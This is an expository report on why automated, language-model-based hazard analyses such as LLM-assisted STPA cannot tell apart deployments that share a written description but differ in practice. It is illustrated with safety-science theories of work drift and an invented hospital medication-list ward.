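# What automated risk analysis misses about the organizations that deploy AI

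## How an automated risk analysis is made

An automated risk analysis is a list or rating of hazards produced mainly by software. Today the software is usually a large language model (a program that writes text in response to written instructions) guided by a template or a taxonomy of known risks. An organization that wants to deploy an AI system describes it in about a page, runs the analysis, and gets back a report on what could go wrong. Human analysts have written hazard reports for more than seventy years, and the automated versions borrow their methods.

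### Hazards, risk and two pictures of work

A *hazard* is a state of a system that leads to harm in bad enough conditions. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) distinguishes the hazard from the harm because engineers control only part of what leads to harm. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind or the location of the nearby city, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. *Risk* measures how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

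A hospital ward is a *sociotechnical system*, meaning that its results depend on how people, technology, rules and organization work together. The term comes from researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London, who studied English coal miners in the middle of the last century. An AI system's *deployment context* is the particular organization in which it is used, including the staff, tasks, tools, pressures and habits there. Two hospitals that buy the same product and adopt the same procedure for it can still be different deployment contexts.

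Safety researchers describe that difference as one between *work-as-imagined* and *work-as-done*. Work-as-imagined is work as procedures describe it and as managers and designers suppose people do it. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, points out that planners usually develop procedures away from the workplace, without up-to-date knowledge of what happens there. Work-as-done is what people actually do, on one occasion or as a routine. In hospitals, according to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, it often means giving a patient the care they need despite some obstacle, without necessarily reporting the obstacle.

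Distinguishing work-as-imagined from work-as-done does not imply that either the procedure or the practice is wrong, and Hollnagel and Clay-Williams count this neutrality among the uses of the two concepts. A departure from procedure can be what keeps patients safe. The distinction matters here because a risk analysis can only examine the description of the work that somebody gives it.

### FMEA, HAZOP and STPA

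In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team asks how each part of a system can fail and what would follow. ECRI's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2019) traces the procedure from a 1949 military manual through NASA's Apollo missions and the Ford Motor Company to health care, where the "parts" are usually the steps of a process. On the worksheet in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *QI Essentials Toolkit*, the team lists the causes and effects of each failure and gives it three scores from 1 to 10, for how likely it is to occur, how likely it is to go unnoticed, and how severe it would be. The team then multiplies the three scores to rank the failures. The VA National Center for Patient Safety, part of the US health service for veterans, replaces the multiplication in its own version with a decision tree and a table of hazard scores.

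A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) starts from what the designers intended. The team divides a process into sections, takes an intended property of each section, such as flow or temperature, and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to get deviations such as "no flow". According to Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, the team then brainstorms the causes of each deviation, its consequences, and the safeguards already in place. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is an international guide to the procedure. On a ward, a team could apply "late" to "the pharmacist reviews the list" and discuss that deviation in the same way.

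*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) grew out of accidents in which no part had failed. Leveson and Thomas describe how car ferries in Washington state came to a standstill because a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car moving with its engine off. The device worked as designed, but cars on a ferry move with their engines off. STPA therefore treats safety as a matter of control. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, then asks how each control action could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. Leveson devised the method, so this claim calls for some caution. STPA has become a favourite for automation because much of it is enumeration.

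In the older methods, a group does the analysis. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement asks for a team that represents every point in the process, the veterans' service asks for a multidisciplinary team with subject experts, and a HAZOP is a group discussion from start to finish. Because someone in the room does the work being analyzed, facts about work-as-done can get into the analysis even if no one has written them down.

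### A worked example

The following ward is invented. Its managers plan to install an AI system and describe it like this:

> The system reads the patient's electronic record and drafts the list of medicines the patient will take after discharge. A pharmacist checks each draft against the record and approves, edits or rejects it. The patient and the family doctor receive the approved list.

An STPA begins with *losses*, the outcomes that the people concerned will not accept. Here the main loss is a patient's death or injury. The next step is to identify hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss. One hazard is that a patient goes home with a medication list that differs from what the doctors intend. A daughter may notice that the blood thinner is missing, but if nobody does, the patient could be harmed. Leveson and Thomas would class "The pharmacist is distracted" as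 a cause. They keep causes out of the hazard list so that analysts do not fix on one and overlook the rest. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint on the whole system, that the list must match the doctors' intentions.

The *control structure* is a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. On this ward, the chief pharmacist sets the checking procedure and the rota, and the ward pharmacist approves or rejects the drafts the AI system produces. As feedback, the ward pharmacist sees the draft and the record, and the chief pharmacist sees a monthly count of approved lists. According to the handbook, a control structure "does not assume obedience", so an arrow in the diagram means only that a channel exists.

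Now the analyst takes each control action and looks for *unsafe control actions*, commands that cause a hazard because they are missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete. Each unsafe control action, turned around, gives a constraint on the person or machine responsible. For the action "approve the draft", the result might be:

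| How the action is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The pharmacist approves no list before the patient leaves | The pharmacist must approve a list before the patient leaves |
| Wrong | The pharmacist approves a draft that lacks a blood thinner the patient still needs | The pharmacist must not approve a draft that differs from the doctors' current orders |
| Badly timed | The pharmacist approves the draft before the doctors enter their last change | The pharmacist must not approve a draft while orders are still open |
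| Wrong duration | Not applicable, since an approval has no duration | None |

The handbook has one more step, *loss scenarios*, in which the analyst explains why an unsafe control action would happen. The causes that Leveson and Thomas list include a controller who receives correct information but is busy with another task, and a way of deciding that became inadequate as circumstances changed. The method can therefore account for the organization, but only if the analyst knows how the organization works. Suppose a colleague left in the spring, the ward pharmacist has covered two wards every afternoon since, and after three o'clock the pharmacist opens only the drafts that the software marks as uncertain. An analyst could learn this by spending an afternoon on the ward, but not from the three-sentence description.

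Human teams do sometimes collect such facts. In a 2023 study from MIT, Leveson, Thomas and two colleagues interviewed fifty people from government agencies, laboratories, health-care organizations and industry before drawing the control structure for American laboratory data. A 2025 MIT analysis of health software at the Department of Veterans Affairs traced recurring weaknesses to limited resources, late or unused feedback, and clinical rules without an owner. So the limits of automated STPA do not all come from STPA itself.

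### The same analysis by machine

Automation is appealing partly because even a small system can produce hundreds of scenarios that somebody has to write and keep up to date. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with 20 control actions. Each action can be unsafe in four ways, so there can be 80 unsafe control actions, and with four types of loss scenario for each, there can be 320 scenarios. In the paper's tool, people still define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. The language model then proposes unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and an engineer rejects the bad ones.

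In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) hand over more of the work to a language model. Their pipeline has five steps: losses, hazards, control structure, unsafe control actions and constraints. The engineer supplies a short file with the system's name, a description in ordinary prose, some candidate control actions, and any assumptions or known limitations. A "starter pack" for medicine, aviation, cars or industry can add losses, hazards and controllers common in that field. The language model then writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely, under a fixed set of instructions.

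From that point, ordinary code decides the structure. It creates four empty slots for each control action of each controller, one for each way the action can be unsafe. The model has to fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. The code then adds a slot for each unsafe control action's constraint. For the invented ward, the pipeline would build a table much like the one above, covering every action in the diagram. It would stop there because loss scenarios are not among its five outputs, so there would be no separate slot for why a pharmacist would approve a wrong draft.

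Eight validators, which are fixed checks in code, then run on the finished text. Seven look for vague wording such as "timely", passive constructions, overconfident claims, missing confidence ratings or statements of limitations, sensitive data, and broken links between items. The eighth compares the standards that the model cites with a reference list. If any check finds an error, the code blocks the PDF and e-mail versions of the report until the engineer fixes the error or records a reason for overriding the block. These checks on the document are useful, but none of them compares it with the system. For example, the sentence "The ward pharmacist SHALL compare every draft with the current orders before approving it" names a responsible person and a testable condition, but it would read just as well if the pharmacist had stopped making the comparison months ago.

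Tetteh and colleagues describe the result as complete "by construction", and it is in the sense that the model cannot skip a slot, as a tired engineer might. In the run they treat as authoritative, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the pipeline's own design and filled all 156 slots. But the slots come from the control structure, which the model drew from the description, so the analysis is complete only relative to that structure.

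The number of unsafe control actions an analysis produces depends on how many control actions the model includes in its drawing of the system. In one test, several models each analyzed the same description of an automatic emergency brake three times. Meta's Llama 3.3 produced about 53 unsafe control actions on average, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced 152. At four slots per control action, that is about 13 control actions in one model's drawing and 38 in the other's. Both analyses were complete by the pipeline's standard. Both models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well draw fuller structures, but those structures would still be based on the description.

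In interactive mode, an engineer can add or correct items after every step, and the model is instructed to ask about anything ambiguous. The pipeline can also run in batch mode, with no one present. The instructions require each report to list the kinds of hazard it may have missed, and give organizational, environmental and human factors as examples. This warning is accurate, but it applies equally to every ward, so it doesn't help distinguish one ward from another.

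### What else counts, and the question that remains

Automated risk analysis here includes language-model hazard analyses, generated impact assessments, and template and taxonomy questionnaires. In a generated impact assessment, a model uses a product description to draft a document on whom an AI system might affect and how. With a questionnaire, someone answers fixed questions or ticks off known risk types, and software turns the answers into a list or a rating. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, judge that impact-assessment templates and structured brainstorming tools find the fairly explicit harms associated with a system's overall purpose, but do not examine its components or who controls them.

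Finally, some tests have one model produce answers and another score them, and use the score in place of a judgement of risk. These scores can be inconsistent. Tetteh and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade five sets of analyses against 21 principles of good practice. GPT-4o's counts ranged from 5 to 21 principles, while a simple keyword scanner found 12 or 13 each time. Later sections cover how well the various tools perform when researchers measure them against human work.

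All of these products start from a written description of the system, and the analysis may miss whatever the description leaves out. When Tetteh and colleagues cut the description of their tool to 66 words, they left out the component that compares the answers of several models. The scanner then found nothing in the analysis about hazards of that comparison.

Automated analysis can sometimes find an organizational hazard without anyone observing the organization. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50 with a person supervising. Finding the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They then designed controls, including a monitoring dashboard, and examined those with the model's help too. They found that nothing in their plan ensured that an operator would look at the dashboard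 regularly, or keep looking once the notifications became tiresome. Language models train on a great deal of text about tired operators and busy hospitals, so a model could write "the pharmacist may be too busy to check the draft" about any ward.

An automated risk analysis would produce the same report, apart from random variation between runs, for two hospital wards with the same software and the same three-sentence description. It would do so even if a pharmacist checked every draft on only one of them, which would make the other ward considerably more dangerous. In this report, *context blindness* means this failure to distinguish deployments that match on paper but differ in practice. How much it matters depends on how many serious hazards depend on facts missing from the description.

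## Why work departs from its description

For some seventy years, researchers who watch people at work have found that practice differs from procedure. Context blindness matters largely because of this difference, since two wards with the same procedures can be unequally dangerous. Researchers have several theories about why practice and procedure differ, and most imply that the difference can grow without anyone noticing.

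### Task and activity

Ergonomists call what a job requires the *task* and what the worker does the *activity*. The distinction goes back to French psychologists who wanted better aptitude tests. Daniellou (2005), in *The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity*, recounts that Pacaud, a researcher at the national railway company, began observing jobs in the field to learn how to validate tests for them. The neuropsychologist Ombredane and the statistician Faverge, working at a centre that selected adults for training courses, found that their tests did not match real work. In their 1955 book, *L'analyse du travail*, they asked analysts to study both a job's requirements and how particular workers meet them.

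*Analysis and models of operators activities in complex natural life environments* (de Montmollin, 1991) concludes from field studies that activities "never conform to the prescribed tasks", perhaps least of all among successful operators, because real situations rarely occur as the planner supposed. Air traffic controllers, for example, changed their procedures as the number of planes rose. "Never" may be too strong, since the studies mostly concerned complex jobs such as running a control room. Very regular production, such as chip-making, can come closer to its description.

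De Montmollin also complained that analysts built a model of an ideal operator from technical documents, performance statistics and interviews, and then tended to judge real operators by it. He thought that analysts could carry methods over from one workplace to another, but findings only "very cautiously".

Hollnagel traces the distinction between work-as-imagined and work-as-done to Ombredane and Faverge, and adds that people imagine their own work as well as other people's. A nurse whose plan for the morning goes wrong will notice by ten o'clock and change it, but a manager who imagined that morning months earlier, in another building, gets no such correction. The manager also has to imagine the conditions of the work, including who will be on duty and whether the equipment will function, so a procedure can be sensible for the conditions the manager imagined but not for those on the actual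 ward.

### What people say about their work

The psychologist Steven Shorrock, who works on air traffic safety, adds two more varieties of work. *Work-as-prescribed* is what rules and procedures require. *Work-as-disclosed* is what people say or write about the work, whether or not they do it themselves. *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed* (2020) gives several reasons why these accounts differ from practice. People may not know the work, may find the technical details hard to convey, or may fear the consequences of being frank.

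Shorrock (2019), in *Whose Work is it Anyway?*, sorts the matches and mismatches between work and descriptions of it into seven types. A "defunct" procedure remains in force on paper although nobody follows it. A "taboo" practice is carried out but not disclosed, and outsiders usually do not imagine it. In "P.R. and subterfuge", people give an account of the work that differs from what they do. Mismatches can also arise without secrecy. "The messy reality", as Shorrock (2017) calls it in *The archetypes of human work*, consists of adjustments and workarounds that insiders no longer find remarkable. A nurse might leave one out of an honest description because it did not seem worth mentioning.

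The paragraph that an organization gives to an automated tool is work-as-disclosed. A manager often writes it and may be repeating the procedure in good faith. If the tool asks whether a pharmacist checks every draft, the manager can sincerely answer yes. Shorrock's classification helps an analyst think of what could be missing, but it doesn't show how common each mismatch is. HindSight, an aviation safety magazine, illustrates the types with short accounts contributed by health-care professionals. These are useful as examples but are poor evidence of how often the mismatches occur.

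### Rasmussen's migration towards the boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who had studied industrial risk for decades, proposed a mechanism to explain why practice moves in a dangerous direction. His argument starts from the freedom that every job leaves workers. People who write instructions usually consider one task at a time, while workers handle several at once, in conditions the writer did not foresee. Workers therefore have to decide for themselves what the instructions leave open, and they practically never follow them to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by working to rule.

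Three boundaries limit how far people can vary the way they work. Beyond the first, the organization fails economically, and beyond the second, the workload becomes unacceptable. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, and crossing it can lead to an accident. Within these limits, people keep trying slightly different ways of working, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas. But managers push for lower cost, and workers discover which methods take less effort. Both pressures move practice away from the economic and workload boundaries, so it tends to migrate towards the boundary of acceptable performance. This migration is harder to prevent because savings appear in the current month's accounts, while a loss of safety may take years to become visible.

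Safeguards can hide the migration, because hazardous systems usually have several defences, and when one lapses, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. How far one person can safely depart from the rules then depends on which defences other people have already let lapse. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. In Rasmussen's diagram of the accident, added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had reduced the ship's stability, while a transfer to a different port, a changed docking procedure and pressure to save time had altered how the crew worked. Different departments and companies made these decisions, and nobody making one could see all the others.

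Removing the immediate cause of an accident may therefore not prevent it, because something else may set it off. Rasmussen also expected people to use up extra safety margins as they adapted to them, and safety campaigns to work only while someone kept pushing. He thought the most promising remedy was to make the boundaries visible and let people practise near them.

To notice migration, an analyst would have to observe the same task at two or more dates, record which other defences were working each time, and know what pressures the staff were under. A single visit can't show how practice is changing. Rasmussen's own evidence included court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, which is a weakness because such reports omit organizations that drifted just as far without an accident. Leveson (2026) provides some support from outside accident inquiries in *Safety-III*, which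 describes how doctors and nurses in busy American outpatient units often waive checklists, pauses before procedures and other safeguards because these slow down care that is supposed to be fast and cheap.

### Shortcuts, anomalies and drift

Hollnagel's *The ETTO Principle* (2009) is about individual decisions. ETTO stands for efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People rarely have the time and information to be as thorough as the rules require and still keep up with the workload, so they trade some of one for the other. They skip a check because the work looks fine or normally is, or because they think a colleague has already checked it or will check it later. When two people rely on each other in this way, a double check can become no check at all. An analyst would have to compare a quiet morning with a busy afternoon and record what people leave out. If asked how they do the job, people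 would probably describe what they do when it is quiet.

People can come to treat a warning sign as normal without taking any shortcut. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). "Deviance" here means that a joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets departed from its expected performance. Rubber rings sealed these joints, and the designers had expected that hot gas would not damage the rings. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they ran tests and concluded that the joint would still seal with a margin to spare. They accepted the risk, and later damage looked like more of something they already understood. On an unusually cold morning in 1986, a joint failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules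 for accepting risks.

To see how a criterion has been relaxed over time, an analyst would need the original criterion and the whole series of decisions that relaxed it. Unlike most of what these theories describe, much of that series is written down, so software could in principle help find it. But each decision may look reasonable on its own, and an analysis that starts from the current criterion would miss the change.

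In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, while an American radar plane was controlling the airspace. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, who had studied the accident as an army officer, attributed it to *practical drift*, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. At first everyone mostly follows the common rules. Then each unit adjusts them to suit its daily work, which does no harm as long as the units seldom depend closely on one another. When they suddenly do, each acts as if the others were still following the original rules. The fighter pilots expected to be the first to enter the zone that day, but the helicopter crews had become used to going in ahead of them. An analyst who watched only one unit would see competent people with sensible habits. To find the hazard, the analyst would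 have to visit several units and compare what each does with what the others believe it does.

David Woods, one of the founders of resilience engineering, argues in his "law of stretched systems" that organizations soon use any improvement to do more work or to work faster. A tool that saves ten minutes per patient leads to more patients or fewer staff. The organization can then become *brittle*, meaning its performance collapses suddenly when demands exceed what it can handle, because nobody has spare time to help. It looks excellent on ordinary days, so the usual performance figures will not reveal the problem. An analyst would have to find out where the saved time went and watch a bad day, noting whom the staff call on for help and whether anyone is free to come.

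### When a workaround protects people

The people involved in these accidents depart from procedure every day. Usually nothing goes wrong, often because of the departure. Hollnagel (2017) argues that such adjustments make work safe and effective but sometimes make it fail, because people with limited resources can only adjust approximately. A workaround may therefore be a hazard, a safeguard, or both.

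Suppose that the pharmacist in the worked example's invented ward has two hours on a busy afternoon to check 40 drafts, six of which contain a serious error. The procedure requires the pharmacist to check all 40, which leaves three minutes for each. At that speed the pharmacist catches half of the errors, or three. The software marks ten drafts as uncertain, and those ten contain four of the errors. If the pharmacist opens only the marked drafts, the pharmacist has twelve minutes for each, which is enough to catch all four. The workaround catches one more error than the procedure, so a manager who enforced the procedure would make the ward more dangerous.

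The supplier then updates the software, which now marks only four drafts as uncertain, with two of the six errors among them. The same habit now takes only 48 minutes but catches two errors, while a hurried check of every draft would still catch three. The chief pharmacist notices the free time and adds a third ward to the afternoon round, as Woods would expect.

For a while few patients come to harm, because the nurses read the list aloud before a patient leaves and compare it with the tablets the patient brought in. No procedure mentions this. The nurses think the pharmacist has checked every draft, and the pharmacist doesn't know that the nurses are catching errors. Then a temporary nurse who doesn't know about the habit works a weekend shift and sends a patient home without the blood thinner.

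An analyst who knew only that the pharmacist was breaking a rule could not tell whether this was good or bad. That depends on how many errors are in the unmarked drafts, on the latest update, and on what the nurses do at the bedside. Hollnagel therefore recommends finding out what shapes the work and keeping its variation within acceptable limits. He rejects both forcing practice to match the procedure and rewriting the procedure to match practice, since practice will keep changing.

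### Leveson's critique and the replies

Hollnagel contrasts two approaches to safety. The goal of *Safety-I*, which he regards as the traditional approach, is for as few things as possible to go wrong. The goal of *Safety-II* is for as many things as possible to go right. Safety-II has become closely associated with resilience engineering, the branch of safety research that studies how people and organizations adapt to the unexpected and how they lose that ability.

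Nancy Leveson, who devised STPA, thinks this contrast misdescribes her profession. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) says that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. In the 2026 version for health care, she argues that engineers have always put prevention first, and that they keep people in automated systems because people can adapt. She also objects to the phrase "things go right". A chemical plant that meets its production quota every day is going right in one sense, but it can release more poison as it does so.

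Another objection to Safety-II draws on Rasmussen's model. According to Leveson, people usually discover a safety boundary only by crossing it, and often nothing happens when they do. Someone who skips a step a hundred times without harm learns that skipping it is safe. The Therac-25, a radiation machine with a design flaw, treated patients hundreds of times before it gave one of them a massive overdose. Leveson concludes that people learn much less from success than from failure, and can learn the wrong thing from it.

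This is a good argument against treating a clean record as proof of safety, but a weaker one against watching how people achieve that record. An observer on the invented ward would discover the unopened drafts and the nurses' bedside check during an ordinary week when nothing went wrong. Accidents are also rare, so an organization that learned only from them would have little to learn from. Leveson herself wants organizations to keep checking, once a system is in use, that the assumptions of its hazard analysis still hold, which in practice requires much the same observation.

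Leveson also rejects the idea that control models leave the organization out, and describes a real case in which a nurse did not give a patient a medicine before an operation. The nurse had never given it before similar operations, and this had caused no harm, but the patient needed it for this new kind of operation and nobody had told the nurse. The usual handover between doctor and nurse did not cover the medicine, the electronic record did not specify who was responsible for it, and everyone thought someone else was giving it. An analysis based on control and feedback found all of these problems, while a simpler one would have found only the nurse's omission.

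The case shows that a control model can represent habits, handovers and mistaken assumptions. However, the investigators did the analysis after the third occurrence, so it does not show that an analyst would have found those facts beforehand. Rasmussen, whose work both camps draw on, also saw risk management as a problem of control, with a structure running from legislators down to the staff who do the work. But he added that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel", and on a ward that channel is usually the people who report what happens there.

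Safety researchers still disagree about how far to rely on people's ability to adapt. Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design* (2020), a blog post sympathetic to both camps, explains that Leveson considers such reliance dangerous and a sign that the designers have not controlled the hazards. Resilience engineers reply that no design is complete, so somebody will always have to fill the gaps. *Safety II professionals*, by Provan, Woods and colleagues, distinguishes managing safety through central control from managing it through "guided adaptability", in which the organization helps its staff adapt safely.

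Leveson answers that staff can adapt only if the design lets them. They need to know that something is wrong in time to act, and they need some means of acting. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and trained operators lost their instruments and much of their ability to intervene. Leveson is surely right that their skill could not make up for this. Managers who expect staff to cope may also spend less on prevention. Even so, staff still have to adapt when their ward is short of a pharmacist.

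### Can anyone test these theories?

Other critics doubt that Safety-II makes many testable claims. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, treats the central claims of Safety-II and related approaches as still lacking empirical support. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, notes that the core arguments in this and two related debates have been "remarkably stable over the years", which suggests that evidence is not settling them. Part of the difficulty is logical, because if adaptation explains both success and failure, any outcome fits the theory unless the theorist says in advance which adjustments will fail and under what conditions.

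Defenders can reply that experiments are a poor guide to this kind of work. De Montmollin pointed out that a laboratory study lasts minutes or hours, while the things that matter in a workplace take weeks, months or years. That is a reason to run long field studies, and each theory does imply something that such a study could contradict:

| Theory | What it leads one to expect | What would count against it |
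|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen: migration | Under lasting pressure on cost and workload, staff drop safeguards more often than they add them | Over several years, units under heavy pressure keep their safeguards as well as units under little |
| Hollnagel: efficiency and thoroughness | People skip more checks as time gets shorter | People skip as many checks on quiet days as on busy ones |
| Vaughan: normalization of deviance | After each harmless anomaly, people accept a little more | Harmless anomalies lead people to tighten limits as often as they relax them |
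| Snook: practical drift | Groups that seldom work closely together become less accurate about each other's practice | After years apart, each group still describes the other's practice correctly |
| Woods: stretched systems | Organizations soon fill the time that a new tool saves | A year later, staff still have the saved time as slack |

Some of these tests would be fairly easy to run. Software that drafts medication lists can record how long a pharmacist keeps each draft open, and a hospital could compare those times with the day's workload or with the times from a year earlier. The hospital couldn't tell from the records whether the pharmacist was reading, but a steady fall in the times would be a reason to check in person. Rasmussen's theory is the hardest to test, because nobody can measure the distance to a boundary whose position they don't know. An organization could still find out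 whether practice was moving, and in which direction.

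## The argument that the limit is structural

If practice departs from procedure as these theories predict, many deployments will match on paper and differ in fact. Better models might learn to tell them apart. There is also an argument that no model could, however good it was, as long as people used it in the usual way. No single author sets the argument out in full, so the version here is a reconstruction:

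1. The content of an automated risk analysis depends only on the written description and the model's general knowledge.
2. Two deployments can share a description and differ in practice.
3. That difference can change the risk.
4. So the analysis is wrong about at least one of the two deployments.

Nothing in the argument depends on how capable the model is, because two wards with the same description give it the same input.

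### Evidence for the second and third premises

Hospitals' drug-alert software provides unusually good data on how much one product's performance can vary between sites. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (2026), Co, Strasberg and colleagues tested Medi-Span, a commercial set of drug-safety rules that hospitals connect to their record systems. In the test, someone enters dangerous orders for fictitious patients and counts how many trigger a warning. With every alert switched on, the product caught 94% of the orders. The hospitals that used it in 2018 caught 65.7% on average, with scores ranging from 24.2% to 100%.

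A written description would normally mention the record system's vendor and the hospital's size, ownership and location. These facts, together with teaching status, hospital group membership and the year, explained only 3.7% of the variation in scores. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) explained 14.6% with similar facts, in a larger sample of 2,314 American hospitals that was not limited to one set of drug rules. It also cites an earlier study in which hospitals with higher scores had fewer preventable drug injuries, so the differences in scores probably matter to patients.

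Co and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to how each hospital configured the product. Those choices are settings, which a longer description could have listed. A study by Westbrook and colleagues, included in the review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), looked at habits instead. Observers in an Australian children's hospital watched nurses give 3,563 doses that policy required two nurses to check independently. The nurses did so for 1.0% of the doses. For 92.5%, the second nurse already had the first nurse's answer (a "primed" check), and for the rest the check was incomplete or absent.

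A departure like this does not always change the risk. Zhao and colleagues point out that researchers still lack good evidence that double-checking prevents more errors than single-checking, so a hospital that neglects it may add little risk. But the third premise is only that a difference in practice *can* change the risk, and sometimes the change is large. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers still rated 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, while inexperienced readers managed only 19.8%, even though "a radiologist reviews each suggestion" would describe both groups.

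### Two wards, one description

Suppose that two wards use the medication-list system from the worked example, and that their managers describe it in the same three sentences. Each ward gets 200 drafts a day, which is more than a real ward would but keeps the arithmetic simple. An error appears in 2% of the drafts, or four a day. On the careful ward, the pharmacist compares every draft with the record and catches 95% of the errors. On the batch-signing ward, the pharmacist approves drafts a screenful at a time and catches 30%. The number of wrong lists that reach patients each day is then:

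- careful ward: 200 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.2
- batch-signing ward: 200 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.30) = 2.8

Over a year that is about 73 wrong lists on one ward and about 1,020 on the other.

An analysis based on the shared description has to give both wards the same estimate, *x* errors a day. This is *x*/0.2 times too high for the careful ward and 2.8/*x* times too low for the batch-signing ward. The product of these two factors is always 14, so the larger one is at least the square root of 14, about 3.7. The best compromise is about 0.75 errors a day. The plain average, 1.5, would be 7.5 times too high for the careful ward.

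The two catch rates are invented, but a study of dictated medical notes suggests they are plausible. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* found an error rate of 7.4% in the software's drafts. Professional transcriptionists reduced it to 0.4%, and the doctors who then reviewed and signed the notes reduced it to 0.3%. The transcriptionists removed about 95% of the errors, and the doctors removed about a quarter of the rest. The comparison is unfair to the doctors because the remaining errors were probably harder to spot, but either step could be described as "a professional reviews the draft".

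A tool could escape the conclusion by giving a range. "Between 0.2 and 2.8 errors a day" is true of both wards, so strictly speaking the argument applies only to an analysis that gives a single figure or rating. But the range is not much help to a manager. Suppose the hospital can afford one extra pharmacist, enough to bring one ward up to a catch rate of 95%. The pharmacist would prevent 2.6 errors a day on the batch-signing ward and none on the careful ward. A manager with identical reports on the two wards might as well choose at random, which would prevent 1.3 errors a day on average, half as many as if the manager knew which ward signed in batches.

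### Possible hazards and present hazards

A language model can easily write "the pharmacist may approve drafts without reading them" about both wards. Whether this counts as finding the hazard depends on what one wants from a risk analysis. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, start from a standard definition of risk as a set of triplets:

*R* = {⟨*sᵢ*, *fᵢ*, *cᵢ*⟩}

Here *sᵢ* is an accident scenario, *fᵢ* its likelihood and *cᵢ* its consequences. The model's sentence supplies a scenario, but the two wards differ in its likelihood, which can't be inferred from the description they share.

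The same failure can also have different consequences in different settings. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot whose arm moves unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not respond to a warning.

Flehmig and colleagues found no standard risk formula with an explicit term for how well the staff, the technology and the organization fit together. They concede that such influences can enter through the other terms, where an analyst may overlook them. The pharmacist's catch rate is one such influence. To address this, they propose a multiplier that raises or lowers the calculated risk. They have not yet tested it on real data, and someone would still have to visit the ward to find its value.

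The distinction between possible and present hazards also affects how researchers score these tools. Suppose three of a hospital's ten wards sign in batches, and a tool warns that each of the ten may do so. Its recall is 100%, because it has flagged all three. Its precision is 30% if each warning counts as a claim that the hazard is present, since seven of the ten are then false, but 100% if each counts only as a claim that the hazard is possible, since all ten are then true.

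A list of possible hazards still helps an inspector decide what to ask, but it is less useful for deciding how to spend money. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that AI governance encourages each company to reduce the possible hazards of its own component, even though harm mostly comes from the way components, people and institutions interact. The essay compares this with New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, where the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system even though weakened public services had also contributed to the deaths.

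### Why the facts are missing

It would be natural to respond by giving the tool more information. Whether that works depends on why the fact is missing.

| Why the fact is missing | Example from the ward | Could more data supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote it down | Nurses compare the list with the patient's own tablets | Yes, if someone watches or asks |
| Someone wrote it down wrongly | The record shows a "check" for every draft in a batch | Yes, but only from a different source |
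| Someone is withholding it | The pharmacist does not tell the manager about the batches | Sometimes, from traces in the software or from people who feel safe to talk |
| It does not exist yet | After six quiet months, the pharmacist begins to skim | Not at the time of the analysis |
| The analysis changes it | The pharmacist reads every draft while the analysts are visiting | Partly, from data collected before and after |

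Incident databases also have large gaps, though they are an obvious place to look for unwritten facts. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department searched hospitals' own reporting systems for cases of harm that an earlier investigation had identified. About half were missing. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, staff had not considered the event to be harm in 46% of the missed cases, and in 18% the hospital did not normally record such events. A tool that read the whole database would therefore be limited by what staff counted as harm.

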